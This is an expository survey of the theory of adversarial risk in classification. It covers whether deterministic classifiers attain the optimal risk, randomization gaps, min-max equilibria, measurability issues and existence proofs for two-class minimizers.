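# Whether deterministic classifiers can attain the optimal adversarial risk with two classes and with more

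## Adversarial risk and the two questions about its minimum

The adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected error when an attacker may move every input by a bounded amount before classification. Researchers became interested in it after finding that changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate image classifier fail. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, mention a slightly altered picture of a dog that a network may label as a hand-blower. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. For the CIFAR collections, two standard sets of small photographs, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, give 0.031 as a typical budget for the change to any single pixel value, or roughly 8 steps on a scale of 255.

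Results on finding a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk appear contradictory, largely because the theorems differ in what the classifier and the attacker are allowed to do. Pinot and colleagues proved that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker who incurs a small penalty for moving points, and they argued for classifiers that choose their labels partly at random. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that an equilibrium does exist with two classes and no such penalty. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, ask how a practitioner should reconcile results of this sort.

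### Classifiers, loss and the attacker

A data point is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its true label y, which is one of K classes. Data points follow a fixed probability distribution. A deterministic classifier f gives each input x a fixed label f(x). Its zero-one loss at (x, y) is 1 if f(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise, and its risk is the expected loss, which is the probability of an error. A randomized classifier h gives each input x a probability distribution over the labels, with entries h_1(x), …, h_K(x), and draws the label from it. Its zero-one loss is 1 − h_y(x), the probability that the drawn label is wrong. Deterministic classifiers are the special case in which, at each input, one label has probability 1.

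Many papers call deterministic classifiers hard and randomized ones soft. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, interpret a soft classifier as a randomized hard one, which is the sense used here. A neural network that computes ten class probabilities and then reports the most probable class is deterministic.

The adversarial risk of h at budget ε is

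R_ε(h) = E [ sup { 1 − h_y(x′) : x′ in B_ε(x) } ].

The ε-ball B_ε(x) contains every point within distance ε of x, and the supremum (the least upper bound, which is the maximum when there is one) represents the attacker's best choice of x′. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary risk. For a deterministic classifier, the expression inside the expectation is 0 if the classifier assigns the label y to every point in the ball, and 1 otherwise. The ball includes its boundary, which matters mainly for measurability.

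A data point keeps its true label wherever the attacker moves it. Pydi and Jog place this convention in the "corrupted-instance" family of definitions and distinguish it from others, such as prediction-change risk. A classifier with no errors on clean data may therefore still have a large adversarial risk. They note that this risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

The supremum in the formula is taken over a probability of error that already averages over the draw of the label. The attacker therefore knows the classifier completely, including its label probabilities at every point, but must choose x′ without seeing or influencing the draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues contrast this with an attacker who may make N independent attempts and needs only one success. If the correct label has probability 0.9 at the best attack point, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time,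 while at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. Randomization looks far less attractive when repeated attempts are allowed, and theorems about the one-attempt risk may not apply in that case.

### Why randomization never helps without an attacker

With no attacker, the classifier can be optimized separately at each input. Let P(k | x) be the probability that the label is k given the input x. A randomized classifier that picks label k with probability h_k(x) is right at x with probability h_1(x)P(1 | x) + … + h_K(x)P(K | x). This is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that maximum when all the weight is on the most probable label. Doing this at every input gives the Bayes classifier. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*,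 therefore note that a hard classifier always solves the ordinary problem, for any number of classes. With two classes, choosing the wrong label at x adds 2|η(x) − ½| to the error there, where η(x) is the probability of class 1 at x. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) averages this quantity to express the ordinary excess risk.

Even if the defender, who chooses the classifier, has only a limited set of deterministic classifiers, picking one at random for each input does not lower the minimum ordinary risk. The ordinary risk of this mixture is the average of the individual risks, so at least one of the classifiers does no worse than the mixture. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, state the general result that, without an attacker, the lowest risk is the same with and without randomization.

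With an attacker, the loss at a data point x depends on the classifier's label probabilities throughout the ball of radius ε around x. Suppose a point z lies within ε of two data points, one of class 1 and one of class 2. The attacker can move either of them to z, where the classifier has only one set of label probabilities for both. Raising h_1(z), the probability of class 1, protects the first data point but leaves less for class 2, since the probabilities sum to 1. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that one cannot find the best classifier by studying the risk one point at a time.

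In their formula for two classes, the extra loss arises near the decision boundary. Let A be the set of inputs with label 1. The attacker defeats any class 2 point within ε of A and any class 1 point within ε of the complement of A. At ε = 0, only one of these conditions holds at each x, so x contributes 1 − η(x) to the risk if it is in A and η(x) otherwise. When ε is positive, an input close enough to the boundary satisfies both conditions and contributes η(x) + (1 − η(x)) = 1, whatever its label. All the probability in a band on either side of the boundary therefore counts toward the risk, so giving a point its more likely label can increase the total risk if doing so requires an additional boundary.

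### Two points that share an attack point

The smallest interesting case has two data points on a line. The point at 0 belongs to class 1 and has probability 0.6, and the point at 1.5 belongs to class 2 and has probability 0.4. Let ε = 1. The points are less than 2ε apart, so the midpoint 0.75 lies in both balls. The classifier that labels each input according to the nearer data point makes no errors on clean data, but its adversarial risk is 1 because the attacker can push either point across the midpoint.

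No classifier can do very well here. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the classifier labels the two data points correctly under the worst attack on each. Both attacks may use the midpoint, so q₁ is at most h_1(0.75) and q₂ is at most h_2(0.75). Hence q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. (Dai and colleagues use the same constraint for any group of data points from different classes whose neighbourhoods overlap.) The overall probability of a correct answer is then

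0.6q₁ + 0.4q₂ ≤ 0.6(q₁ + q₂) ≤ 0.6,

and every classifier, randomized or not, has adversarial risk at least 0.4. The constant classifier that answers 1 everywhere attains this bound: the attacker can do nothing about the first point, and the second was wrong to begin with.

Adding randomness to the constant classifier raises its adversarial risk. If it answers 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, the risk is 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1. If the masses were 0.5 each, the risk would be 0.5 for every p, so randomizing would make no difference.

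The constant classifier is an adversarial Bayes classifier, which means that no deterministic classifier has lower adversarial risk. So is the classifier that outputs 2 at the single input 1.5 and 1 everywhere else. Its adversarial risk is also 0.4, because the attacker cannot move the first point as far as 1.5, and it makes no errors on clean data. In the terminology of *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the two are equivalent up to degeneracy, meaning that every set between the intersection and the union of their class 1 regions is also optimal.

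### Attaining the minimum, and the randomization gap

In the two-point example, one deterministic classifier attains a bound that holds for all classifiers. Let R*_det be the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the adversarial risks of deterministic classifiers, and let R*_rand be the infimum for randomized ones. In general, a deterministic classifier attains the optimal risk only if R*_det equals R*_rand and some deterministic classifier has risk exactly R*_det. The second condition doesn't follow from the first, because an infimum need not belong to the set it bounds. For example, the infimum of the numbers 1, ½, ⅓ and so on is 0, but none of them equals 0.

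One question is whether some classifier attains the infimum. There are always deterministic classifiers whose risks approach R*_det, but the classifiers may not converge to a deterministic one. For example, if a sequence alternates between two labels in ever thinner stripes, then averaged over any fixed region it tends to a classifier that picks each label with probability 1/2. Randomized classifiers avoid this problem because the average of two of them is again a randomized classifier. García Trillos and colleagues describe them as a convex relaxation of the deterministic ones, but still regard the existence of a minimizer under attack as unclear until proved, because the supremum over a ball makes the worst-case loss hard to handle in the limit.

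In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) define the randomization gap as R*_det − R*_rand, the infimum of the adversarial risk over deterministic classifiers minus the infimum over randomized ones. The gap is never negative, because every deterministic classifier is also a randomized one. A gap of zero does not guarantee that any deterministic classifier attains the common value. The gap can also be positive when an adversarial Bayes classifier exists, and with three classes it is positive for some data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) cites the theorem that a deterministic optimum always exists for two classes when the choice of classifier is unrestricted.

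A gap is possible because a mixture's adversarial risk, unlike its ordinary risk, need not equal the average of its classifiers' risks. The attacker has to choose one x′ against the whole mixture, and an x′ that fools one classifier may not fool another. Meunier and colleagues give a small example with two classes, −1 and +1, and ε = 1. The data of class −1 lie at 0, with probability ½, and the data of class +1 lie at −1 and 1, with probability ¼ each. The classifier f₁ answers +1 to the left of −½ and −1 to the right of it, while f₂ is its mirror image and answers +1 only to the right of ½. Each has ordinary risk ¼, but the attacker can fool either one on every data point, so each has adversarial risk 1. Suppose a fair coin decides between f₁ and f₂. Moving the data at 0 to the left fools only f₁, and moving them to the right fools only f₂, so half of these attacks fail and the adversarial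 risk drops to ¾.

The mixture has lower adversarial risk than either of the two classifiers it combines, but higher risk than the constant classifier that always answers −1, which has adversarial risk ½ on the same data. The example therefore doesn't show that randomization improves on the best deterministic classifier with two classes. Anyone claiming that randomization helps has to specify which deterministic classifiers they are comparing it with.

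### Min-max, max-min and equilibrium

Adversarial risk assumes that the defender commits to a classifier before the attacker responds. Suppose r(h, a) is the expected error when the defender uses the classifier h and the attacker uses the strategy a, a rule for moving labelled inputs within the budget. The lowest adversarial risk is the min-max value, inf over h of sup over a of r(h, a). The max-min value, sup over a of inf over h of r(h, a), reverses the order, so the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best classifier for the displaced data. Max-min never exceeds min-max because, for any h and a, the best classifier against a has an error of at most r(h, a), and the worst attack on h causes an error of at least r(h, a).

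An equilibrium is a pair (h*, a*) in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so r(h*, a) ≤ r(h*, a*) ≤ r(h, a*) for every h and a. Meunier and colleagues state that such a pair exists exactly when h* attains the min-max, a* attains the max-min, and the two values are equal. The equilibrium is pure if neither strategy is randomized. An optimal classifier has to meet only the condition on h*, so it can exist without an equilibrium.

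The two-point example has a pure equilibrium. The attacker moves both data points to 0.75, where class 1 has probability 0.6, so every classifier errs at least 0.4 of the time. The constant classifier that predicts class 1 errs exactly 0.4 of the time under any attack.

Suppose that the defender in the example must choose either f₁ or f₂, without mixing them. Both attain the min-max value of 1, so an optimal classifier exists. Now suppose that the attacker goes first and must use an attack map, which sends each labelled input to one fixed point. Moving the data at −1 and 1 to 0 defeats both classifiers, but no single destination for the data at 0 defeats both, so the defender can always keep the risk to ½. Max-min is therefore ½ while min-max is 1, and no pair of choices is stable, because the attacker moves the data at 0 to the side where the current classifier fails, and the defender then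 does better by switching to the other classifier. An attack plan may split the probability at one labelled input among several points. Sending half of the data at 0 in each direction raises max-min to ¾, which is still below 1. Min-max falls to ¾ only if the defender may also mix, and there is then an equilibrium in which the defender chooses f₁ or f₂ with equal probability and the attacker splits the data at 0 equally between the two directions.

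The difference between maps and plans matters only when the attacker commits first. Against a classifier already in place, splitting the probability among several equally good destinations gains nothing over choosing one of them. Under the continuity conditions that Meunier and colleagues assume for the loss, a map is always among the attacker's best replies, so the adversarial risk is the same either way. For equilibria, it matters whether the attacker may use plans, and calling an equilibrium "pure" does not specify this. Pinot and colleagues allow the attacker only maps. Pydi and Jog let the attacker choose any perturbed class distributions within the budget, which admits plans, and still call the resulting equilibrium pure. They also prove that min-max and max-min agree in certain general metric spaces, but there the proof supplies no optimal classifier. Those theorems guarantee only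 an approximate equilibrium for every δ > 0, in which neither side can gain more than δ by deviating.

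## Measurability of the worst-case loss

The adversarial risk is the expected value of the worst-case loss, so it is defined only if that loss is measurable. Classifiers for which it isn't measurable are unlikely to arise in practice, but theorems about optimal classifiers cover very large families, so a proof has to specify the family and define the integral for every classifier in it. Papers do this in different ways, which partly explains why results that look alike cover different cases.

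### Borel sets and uncountable suprema

A probability distribution on Euclidean space gives a probability to every Borel set, but not to every set of points. The Borel sets form the smallest σ-algebra that contains all open sets. A σ-algebra is a collection of sets that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any countable list of its members. A function g is Borel if, for every number t, the set of points where g exceeds t is a Borel set. Every bounded Borel function has an expected value.

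The supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, because the set where it exceeds t is the union of the sets where each function exceeds t, and a countable union of Borel sets is Borel. But the attacker chooses among uncountably many points in a ball, and an uncountable union of Borel sets need not be Borel, since every set is the union of its single points.

With two classes and a deterministic classifier, whether the worst-case loss is measurable depends on the expansion of a set. Let A again be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, and let its expansion A^ε contain every point within distance ε of some point of A. Every class 2 input in A^ε counts as an error, so computing the risk requires A^ε to have a probability. Randomized classifiers raise the same question because, as Pydi and Jog show, the supremum of a function over the ball around x exceeds t exactly when x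 lies in the expansion of the set where the function exceeds t.

The expansion A^ε is the projection onto the first coordinate of the set of pairs (x, a) in which a belongs to A and x is within ε of a. If A is Borel, this set of pairs is Borel too. However, the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel, contrary to what Henri Lebesgue wrote in 1905.

Pydi and Jog construct a classifier whose set A is Borel but whose expansion A^ε is not. They start with a Borel subset S of the square [−ε, ε]² whose projection S₁ onto the first axis is not Borel. They bend the square into half of a cylinder of radius ε by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)), and A is the image of S. Each point of the half-cylinder is at distance ε from the central axis, so the ball of radius ε around it touches the axis only at (x₁, 0, 0). The part of A^ε on the axis is therefore a copy of S₁. If A^ε were Borel, S₁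 would be too, so A^ε is not Borel.

The worst-case loss is measurable for a neural network with continuous outputs. The region where the network reports a given label is a countable union of closed, bounded sets, even when a rule is needed to break ties between labels. Expanding a closed, bounded set gives another closed, bounded set, so the expanded region is also a countable union of such sets and therefore Borel.

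### Open balls

The simplest remedy is to forbid moves of length exactly ε, so that the attacker chooses from an open ball. The expansion of A is then a union of open balls, which is always open, so the worst-case loss is Borel measurable for every classifier. García Trillos and colleagues call this the open-ball model and study it alongside a closed-ball model and a distributional one.

Another quick fix still allows moves of exactly ε but replaces A^ε with the set of all points whose distance to A is at most ε. This set is closed and therefore Borel. Pydi and Jog point out that it can include points that the attacker cannot bring into A without moving them more than ε. For example, if A is the interval (0, 1], which excludes 0, the point −ε is at distance ε from A, but every point of A is more than ε away from it.

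The discrepancy disappears when each class has a probability density on Euclidean space. Open-ball expansion, closed-ball expansion and this larger closed set can differ only in points whose distance to A is exactly ε. Pydi and Jog show that these points form a porous set. For every small r, the ball of radius r around any such point contains a ball of radius r/4 with no such points in it, centered a distance r/2 toward A. Porous sets have zero volume, so a distribution with a density gives them probability 0.

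### Closed balls and the universal σ-algebra

Data need not have densities, and most of the literature uses closed balls. The usual remedy in that setting is to enlarge the class of measurable sets. Let ν be a finite Borel measure, such as a probability distribution. A set E belongs to the completion for ν if there are Borel sets B₁ ⊆ E ⊆ B₂ with ν(B₁) = ν(B₂), and ν(E) is then defined as that common value. A set is universally measurable if it belongs to the completion for every finite Borel measure, where B₁ and B₂ may depend on the measure. The universally measurable sets form the universal σ-algebra.

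Completing only the distribution of the clean data would not be enough for everything that follows, because the attacker moves the data and can give high probability to a set that is negligible under the clean distribution.

Pydi and Jog prove that the expansion of a Borel set is universally measurable in every Polish space, that is, every complete metric space with a countable dense subset, so their closed-ball risk is well defined for any Borel decision region. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) has the shortest proof. The proof is to write A^ε as the projection described above and apply the classical theorem that projections of Borel sets are universally measurable, though not always Borel. García Trillos and colleagues trace that theorem to Luzin and Sierpiński and apply it to each label probability of a randomized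 classifier, so the risk is well defined for any number of classes.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, work only in Euclidean space but state the stronger result that if a function is universally measurable, so is its supremum over the closed ball around each point. Such a result would let one expand sets repeatedly without leaving the universal σ-algebra. Awasthi and colleagues do this in their proof that a deterministic minimizer exists, and they state the corresponding theorem for sets.

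Both proofs use the map that sends a perturbation v and a point x to the pair (v, x + v), and both wrongly assume that it maps the product of the ball and A onto the product of the ball and A^ε. If A is the single point 0, for example, the image contains only the pairs (v, v). Recovering A^ε from the actual image requires a projection, and the projection of a universally measurable set may not be universally measurable. The conclusion still holds when the original set or function is Borel, because the projection theorem then applies. The extended version by Awasthi and colleagues corrects another overstatement in the original conference paper, about arbitrary metric spaces.

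### Universally measurable and Lebesgue measurable sets

On Euclidean space there is a more familiar enlargement of the Borel sets. The Lebesgue measurable sets are the completion for ordinary length, area or volume. Every universally measurable set is Lebesgue measurable, because volume is one of the measures for which the sandwiching has to work. (Volume is infinite on the whole space, but a normal distribution has the same sets of measure zero.)

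Some Lebesgue measurable sets are not universally measurable, although García Trillos and colleagues remark that the two collections coincide. The Cantor set, which contains a counterexample, consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 that have a base-3 expansion using only the digits 0 and 2. It has length zero, so all of its subsets are Lebesgue measurable. Choosing each digit by a fair coin toss gives a probability distribution that puts all its mass on the Cantor set. Replacing every digit 2 by 1 and reading the result in base 2 turns this distribution into the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The points of the Cantor set that this map sends into a non-Lebesgue-measurable subset of the interval therefore form a set that is not measurable under the coin-toss distribution, even after completion. This set is Lebesgue measurable but not universally measurable.

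The mistaken remark does not affect the existence theorems of García Trillos and colleagues, because those theorems cover only Borel classifiers. It does show why one of Pydi and Jog's statements needs a restriction. They prove correctly that in Euclidean space the expansion of a Lebesgue measurable set is Lebesgue measurable, and they conclude that the risk of a Lebesgue measurable decision region is well defined for any pair of class distributions. This conclusion holds if both classes have densities. But if one class follows the coin-toss distribution on the Cantor set, the error of a Lebesgue measurable region may be undefined even without an attacker.

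### An attacker who picks a distribution

The remaining remedy removes the supremum from inside the integral. In the distributional model, the attacker replaces the whole distribution of each class with another one, and the classifier's error is then an ordinary expected value of a Borel function. García Trillos and colleagues write μ for the data distribution and let the attacker maximize

R(h, ν) − C(μ, ν)

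over all distributions ν of labelled inputs. R(h, ν) is the ordinary risk of h on data from ν, and C(μ, ν) is the lowest total cost of transporting μ to ν without changing any labels. To represent a budget, they make a move free if its length is at most ε and infinitely expensive otherwise. The attacker may then choose exactly those distributions that some attack plan can produce.

Pydi and Jog prove that, for a Borel decision region A in a Polish space, this attacker does exactly as well as the one who moves each point separately. If the inputs of one class follow a distribution μ₁, the largest probability that the attacker can move into A is μ₁(A^ε). The attacker cannot exceed this value, because any point that ends up in A must have started within ε of A. To reach it, the attacker must choose a destination in A for every x in A^ε so that the choices form a measurable map. A measurable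 selection theorem guarantees that such a map exists, and this map attains the maximum.

For functions, and hence for randomized classifiers, the suprema for the two attackers are still equal, but neither attacker necessarily has an optimal attack, because a loss can approach its supremum over the ball without reaching it. Frank and Niles-Weed prove the equality for Borel functions on Euclidean space by choosing, for each δ > 0, a measurable map that sends every point to one where the loss is within δ of the supremum, and then letting δ tend to zero. Pydi and Jog prove a version for Polish spaces, in which the attacker attains the maximum if the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the loss never approaches a value higher than its value at x along a sequence of points converging to x.

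### Finding optimal classifiers that are Borel

Even when every Borel classifier has a well-defined risk, the best classifier may not be Borel. According to García Trillos and colleagues, earlier work on the closed-ball model considered two classes in Euclidean space and looked for minimizers in the larger family of universally measurable classifiers. They obtain a Borel minimizer, possibly randomized, for any number of classes in any metric space where bounded sets have compact closure. Such spaces include Euclidean space and finite-dimensional manifolds but not every Polish space.

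The starting point is a dual problem, which assigns a number g_i(x) between 0 and 1 to each data point x of class i. This number is the probability of a correct answer at x that an optimal classifier can guarantee under the worst attack. It suggests a classifier that, at a point z, gives label i the largest g_i(x) among the class i data points within ε of z. These probabilities sum to at most 1, because data points of different classes that can all be moved to z must share the label probabilities there. But this definition again takes a supremum over what may be uncountably many points, and the dual problem determines g_i only up to sets of probability zero, so the resulting classifier is not guaranteed to be Borel.

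García Trillos and colleagues avoid this by softening the budget. They approximate the all-or-nothing cost from below by a sequence of continuous costs c_n. In Euclidean space, the nth cost of a move of length d is

c_n = min{ n · max(d − ε, 0), n },

so moves within the budget remain free, while longer ones become ever more expensive as n grows. For each n, the dual problem has a continuous solution g_i^n, and the corresponding classifier gives label i the probability

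f_i^n(z) = max{ 0, sup over x of [ g_i^n(x) − c_n(x, z) ] }.

A supremum of continuous functions is Borel, even over uncountably many x, because the set where it exceeds t is a union of open sets and is therefore open. Every f^n is therefore Borel. The paper defines the final classifier by taking the upper limit of the sequence f_i^n(z) for each label i separately, and the upper limit of a sequence of Borel functions is Borel. It then uses the convergence of the dual solutions to show that the classifier's risk is optimal.

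The proof needs a small repair because it takes upper limits label by label, and these may add up to more than 1. For example, the proof does not rule out label probabilities at z that alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which case both upper limits would be 1. It is enough to average the classifiers first, so that the corresponding averages of g_i^n converge at almost every data point, and then take lower limits. The averaged label probabilities still sum to at most 1, as do their lower limits, and the inequality linking f_i^n to g_i^n still holds after both steps. Any leftover probability can go to an arbitrary label without raising the risk.

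The resulting classifier is optimal in both the distributional and closed-ball models. With two classes, García Trillos and colleagues also derive a deterministic Borel minimizer, so the universal σ-algebra is needed only to define the closed-ball integral, not to find a solution. They described the two-class result as an improvement on earlier results in the 2023 version, but only as an alternative proof in the 2024 journal version.

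### When open and closed balls have the same optimum

Let R°(ε) be the lowest adversarial risk with open balls and R(ε) the lowest with closed balls. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the two are equal for all but at most countably many values of ε. An open ball of radius ε lies inside the closed one, which lies inside any slightly larger open ball, so for every δ > 0

R°(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ R°(ε + δ).

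R°(ε) never decreases as ε grows, and it stays between 0 and 1. For each n, it therefore has fewer than n jumps larger than 1/n, so it has at most countably many jumps in total. Wherever it does not jump, the right-hand side approaches R°(ε) as δ shrinks to 0, so the two optima coincide.

At these values of ε, every optimal classifier for closed balls is also optimal for open balls, but the converse can fail. For example, if half of the data is at 0 with label 1, half is at 2 with label 2, and ε = 0.6, the optimal risk is 0 for both kinds of ball. The classifier that answers 1 below 0.6 and 2 from 0.6 upward has risk 0 for open balls, but with closed balls the attacker can move the data at 0 to exactly 0.6, which raises the risk to ½.

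The optima themselves differ between open and closed balls on the same data when ε = 1, where the two masses are exactly 2ε apart. The open balls (−1, 1) and (1, 3) are disjoint, so a classifier that switches labels at 1 makes no errors, and R°(1) = 0. The closed balls share the point 1, so no classifier does better than a constant one, as in the earlier two-point example, and R(1) = ½. For smaller ε both optima are 0, and for larger ε both are ½.

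García Trillos and colleagues give this exception for two points at any distance, but it depends on the space containing a midpoint. If the space contained only the two points, neither point's ball would contain the other point at ε = 1, and both optima would be 0. The exceptional budget would then be 2, the full distance between them.

For finite two-class data in Euclidean space, an exception can occur only when ε is exactly half the distance between two data points of different classes. If all classes have densities, no exception occurs at any ε, because the points at distance exactly ε from any given set have probability 0. Digital photographs are closer to the finite case. If pixel values come in steps of 1/255 and ε is 8 steps per pixel, two images whose largest pixel difference is 16 steps are exactly 2ε apart, and they conflict only if the ball includes its boundary.

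## Existence of an optimal deterministic classifier with two classes

As before, let A be the set of inputs that a two-class classifier labels 1, Aᶜ its complement and A^ε its expansion. Let P₁(E) be the probability that a data point belongs to class 1 and has its input in E, and define P₂(E) likewise for class 2. The adversarial risk is then

R_ε(A) = P₂(A^ε) + P₁((Aᶜ)^ε).

Awasthi and colleagues minimize this expression over sets. They also define a contraction A^−ε, which contains the points whose entire ε-ball lies in A. It is the complement of (Aᶜ)^ε, so the class 1 points in A^−ε are exactly those that the attacker cannot defeat. If w₁ is the total probability of class 1, then

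R_ε(A) = P₂(A^ε) + w₁ − P₁(A^−ε).

A good classifier therefore keeps its expansion away from the class 2 data and its contraction around the class 1 data.

### Why a minimizing sequence need not converge to a set

As noted earlier, sets A₁, A₂, … whose risks approach the infimum may fail to converge to a set. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies a distribution on the line that illustrates this difficulty. Class 2 has density 1/5 on [−¼, ¼], and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1]. With ε = ⅛, the classifier that assigns every point to class 1 misclassifies all of class 2, so its adversarial risk is 0.1, and no classifier has a lower one. Relabelling any part of [−⅛, ⅛] as 2 leaves the risk unchanged, because all class 1 data lie more than ⅛ away from that interval and 0 is the only class 2 point whose whole ε-ball lies inside it.

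Let A_n be the real line without the points of [−⅛, ⅛] whose nth binary digit is 1 after the interval is rescaled to [0, 1]. Every A_n is optimal, but its stripes get thinner as n grows. Almost every point of the interval switches label infinitely often, and the same holds along every subsequence. The expansions do converge, since A_n^ε is the whole line for every n and the expansion of the complement approaches [−¼, ¼] as n grows.

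An existence proof needs a notion of convergence under which every sequence has a convergent subsequence. It must then construct a set from the limit and show that this set's risk is no higher than the limit of the risks. Awasthi and colleagues do this by looking for convergence in the expansions.

### A minimizer built from a sequence of sets

Their theorem covers inputs in d-dimensional Euclidean space and an attacker who can move each input anywhere within a closed ball in any norm. At least one of P₁ and P₂ must have a density, and the classifiers are universally measurable sets. The original conference version covered fewer norms and omitted the density assumption.

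The proof uses two set limits. The limsup of a sequence of sets contains the points that belong to infinitely many of them, and the liminf contains the points that belong to all but finitely many. The complement of limsup A_n is the liminf of the complements.

By a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets, any sequence of sets in Euclidean space has a subsequence A_n that converges in a coarse sense to a closed set L. Every point of L is a limit of points a_n in A_n, and L contains every limit of points chosen from infinitely many of the A_n. In the striped example, L is the whole line.

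Coarse convergence is enough to control the expansions. If x is less than ε from L, it is less than ε from A_n for all large n, and so lies in A_n^ε. If x is more than ε from L, it lies outside A_n^ε for all large n. Only points at distance exactly ε from L can keep switching between inside and outside, and the set of these points has zero volume. Awasthi and colleagues prove the corresponding fact by showing that each boundary point of the limiting expansion touches a ball of radius ε inside the expansion. By Lebesgue's differentiation theorem, this is impossible if the boundary has positive volume.

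If x is within ε of a point that belongs to infinitely many A_n, then x belongs to infinitely many of the expansions A_n^ε. Hence (limsup A_n)^ε is contained in limsup A_n^ε, and the same argument works for liminf.

Suppose that P₂ has a density, and let A = limsup A_n along the subsequence. Then

P₂(A^ε) ≤ P₂(limsup A_n^ε) = P₂(liminf A_n^ε) ≤ liminf P₂(A_n^ε),

P₁((Aᶜ)^ε) ≤ P₁(liminf (A_nᶜ)^ε) ≤ liminf P₁((A_nᶜ)^ε).

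The last inequality in each line follows from Fatou's lemma. Adding the two lines shows that R_ε(A) is at most the infimum, so A is optimal. Only the equality in the first line uses the density, so it is enough for one class to have one. If that class is class 1, the same argument works with A = liminf A_n. The printed proof attaches the class weights to the wrong terms, but this is harmless because the argument is symmetric. The limsup of Borel sets is Borel, so starting from Borel sets also avoids the problem of expanding sets that are only universally measurable.

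Besides existence, the argument shows that every minimizing sequence has a subsequence whose limsup is optimal. Awasthi and colleagues contrast this with the function sin²x, which attains its minimum at every multiple of π. The sequence π, 2π, 3π, … minimizes it but has no convergent subsequence. In the striped example, the limsup contains almost all of [−⅛, ⅛] and the liminf contains almost none of it, and both are optimal.

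This proof can fail without a density, because a distribution concentrated on a curve may put positive probability on the points at distance exactly ε from L. But Frank cites a theorem that gives a Borel minimizer for closed balls in Euclidean space without assuming a density. Less was known in 2021 about attacks other than adding a small vector. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a minimizer exists for a simple model of replacing characters in a string, but leave the question open for attacks that rescale coordinates or rotate the input.

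### Ordinary risk plus a perimeter

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, work with open balls and Borel sets. They start from the observation that a misclassified point remains an error under attack, since the attacker can leave it where it is. The attack therefore adds only the correctly classified points near the boundary:

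R_ε(A) = R₀(A) + ε Per_ε(A), where

ε Per_ε(A) = P₂({x outside A : dist(x, A) < ε}) + P₁({x in A : dist(x, Aᶜ) < ε}).

R₀ is the ordinary risk. Per_ε is a nonlocal perimeter, which divides the probability in a strip along the boundary by the strip's width. For smooth boundaries and densities, it should approach the boundary's length or area, weighted by the data density, as ε shrinks. In the earlier example with masses 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 1.5, the nearest-point classifier has ordinary risk 0 and a perimeter term of 1, while the constant classifier has ordinary risk 0.4 and a perimeter term of 0.

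The perimeter is submodular, which means that

Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B).

Because of this property, the problem becomes convex when it is extended from sets to functions. Researchers in image processing have long studied such problems, in which they look for a shape that fits a noisy picture but has a short outline.

In the extended problem, a function u with values between 0 and 1 replaces A, and the risk becomes

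∫ sup { u(z) : z in B_ε(x) } dP₂(x) + ∫ (1 − inf { u(z) : z in B_ε(x) }) dP₁(x).

This is the adversarial risk of a randomized classifier that answers 1 with probability u. Unlike sets, such functions have a compactness property. For a suitable reference measure ν, any sequence of them has a subsequence whose ν-averages over every region of finite positive measure converge to those of a single function u. If ν is ordinary length, the stripes converge in this sense to u = ½ on [−⅛, ⅛].

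The limit determines u only up to sets of ν-measure zero, but the attacker can exploit a single mislabelled point. Bungert and colleagues therefore first replace the supremum with the ν-essential supremum, which ignores sets of ν-measure zero. A poor choice of ν would change the problem. Suppose class 2 sits at −1 and class 1 at 1, each with probability ½, and ν is the data distribution itself. The essential supremum then confines the attacker to those two points, so the optimal risk would be 0 for every ε below 2, whereas the true optimal risk is ½ once ε exceeds 1.

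To prevent this, ν has to give positive measure to every neighbourhood of every point that the attacker can reach, and to every set that has positive probability under the data. It also has to satisfy local doubling, a mild regularity condition, so that averages over shrinking balls around x recover u(x) at almost every x. In Euclidean space, Bungert and colleagues obtain ν by adding a Gaussian distribution to the data distribution. This gives every ball positive measure, so the same ν works for every ε. Finite data sets and distributions with densities satisfy local doubling. In Euclidean space the condition isn't needed, because a theorem of Besicovitch gives the averaging property for every finite Borel measure.

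The existence proof takes a minimizing sequence of sets A_n with limit u. The ordinary risk of A_n converges to that of u because it is an average with fixed weights. For the attacked part of the risk, the proof uses the fact that the average of a function over a small ball cannot exceed its essential supremum there. It follows that the essential supremum of u over an ε-ball is at most the lower limit of the essential suprema for the sets A_n. The same reasoning applies to infima, and Fatou's lemma then shows that the risk of u is no higher than the infimum of the risk over sets. Averaging over thresholds t between 0 and 1 shows that the set {u ≥ t} is optimal for almost every t.

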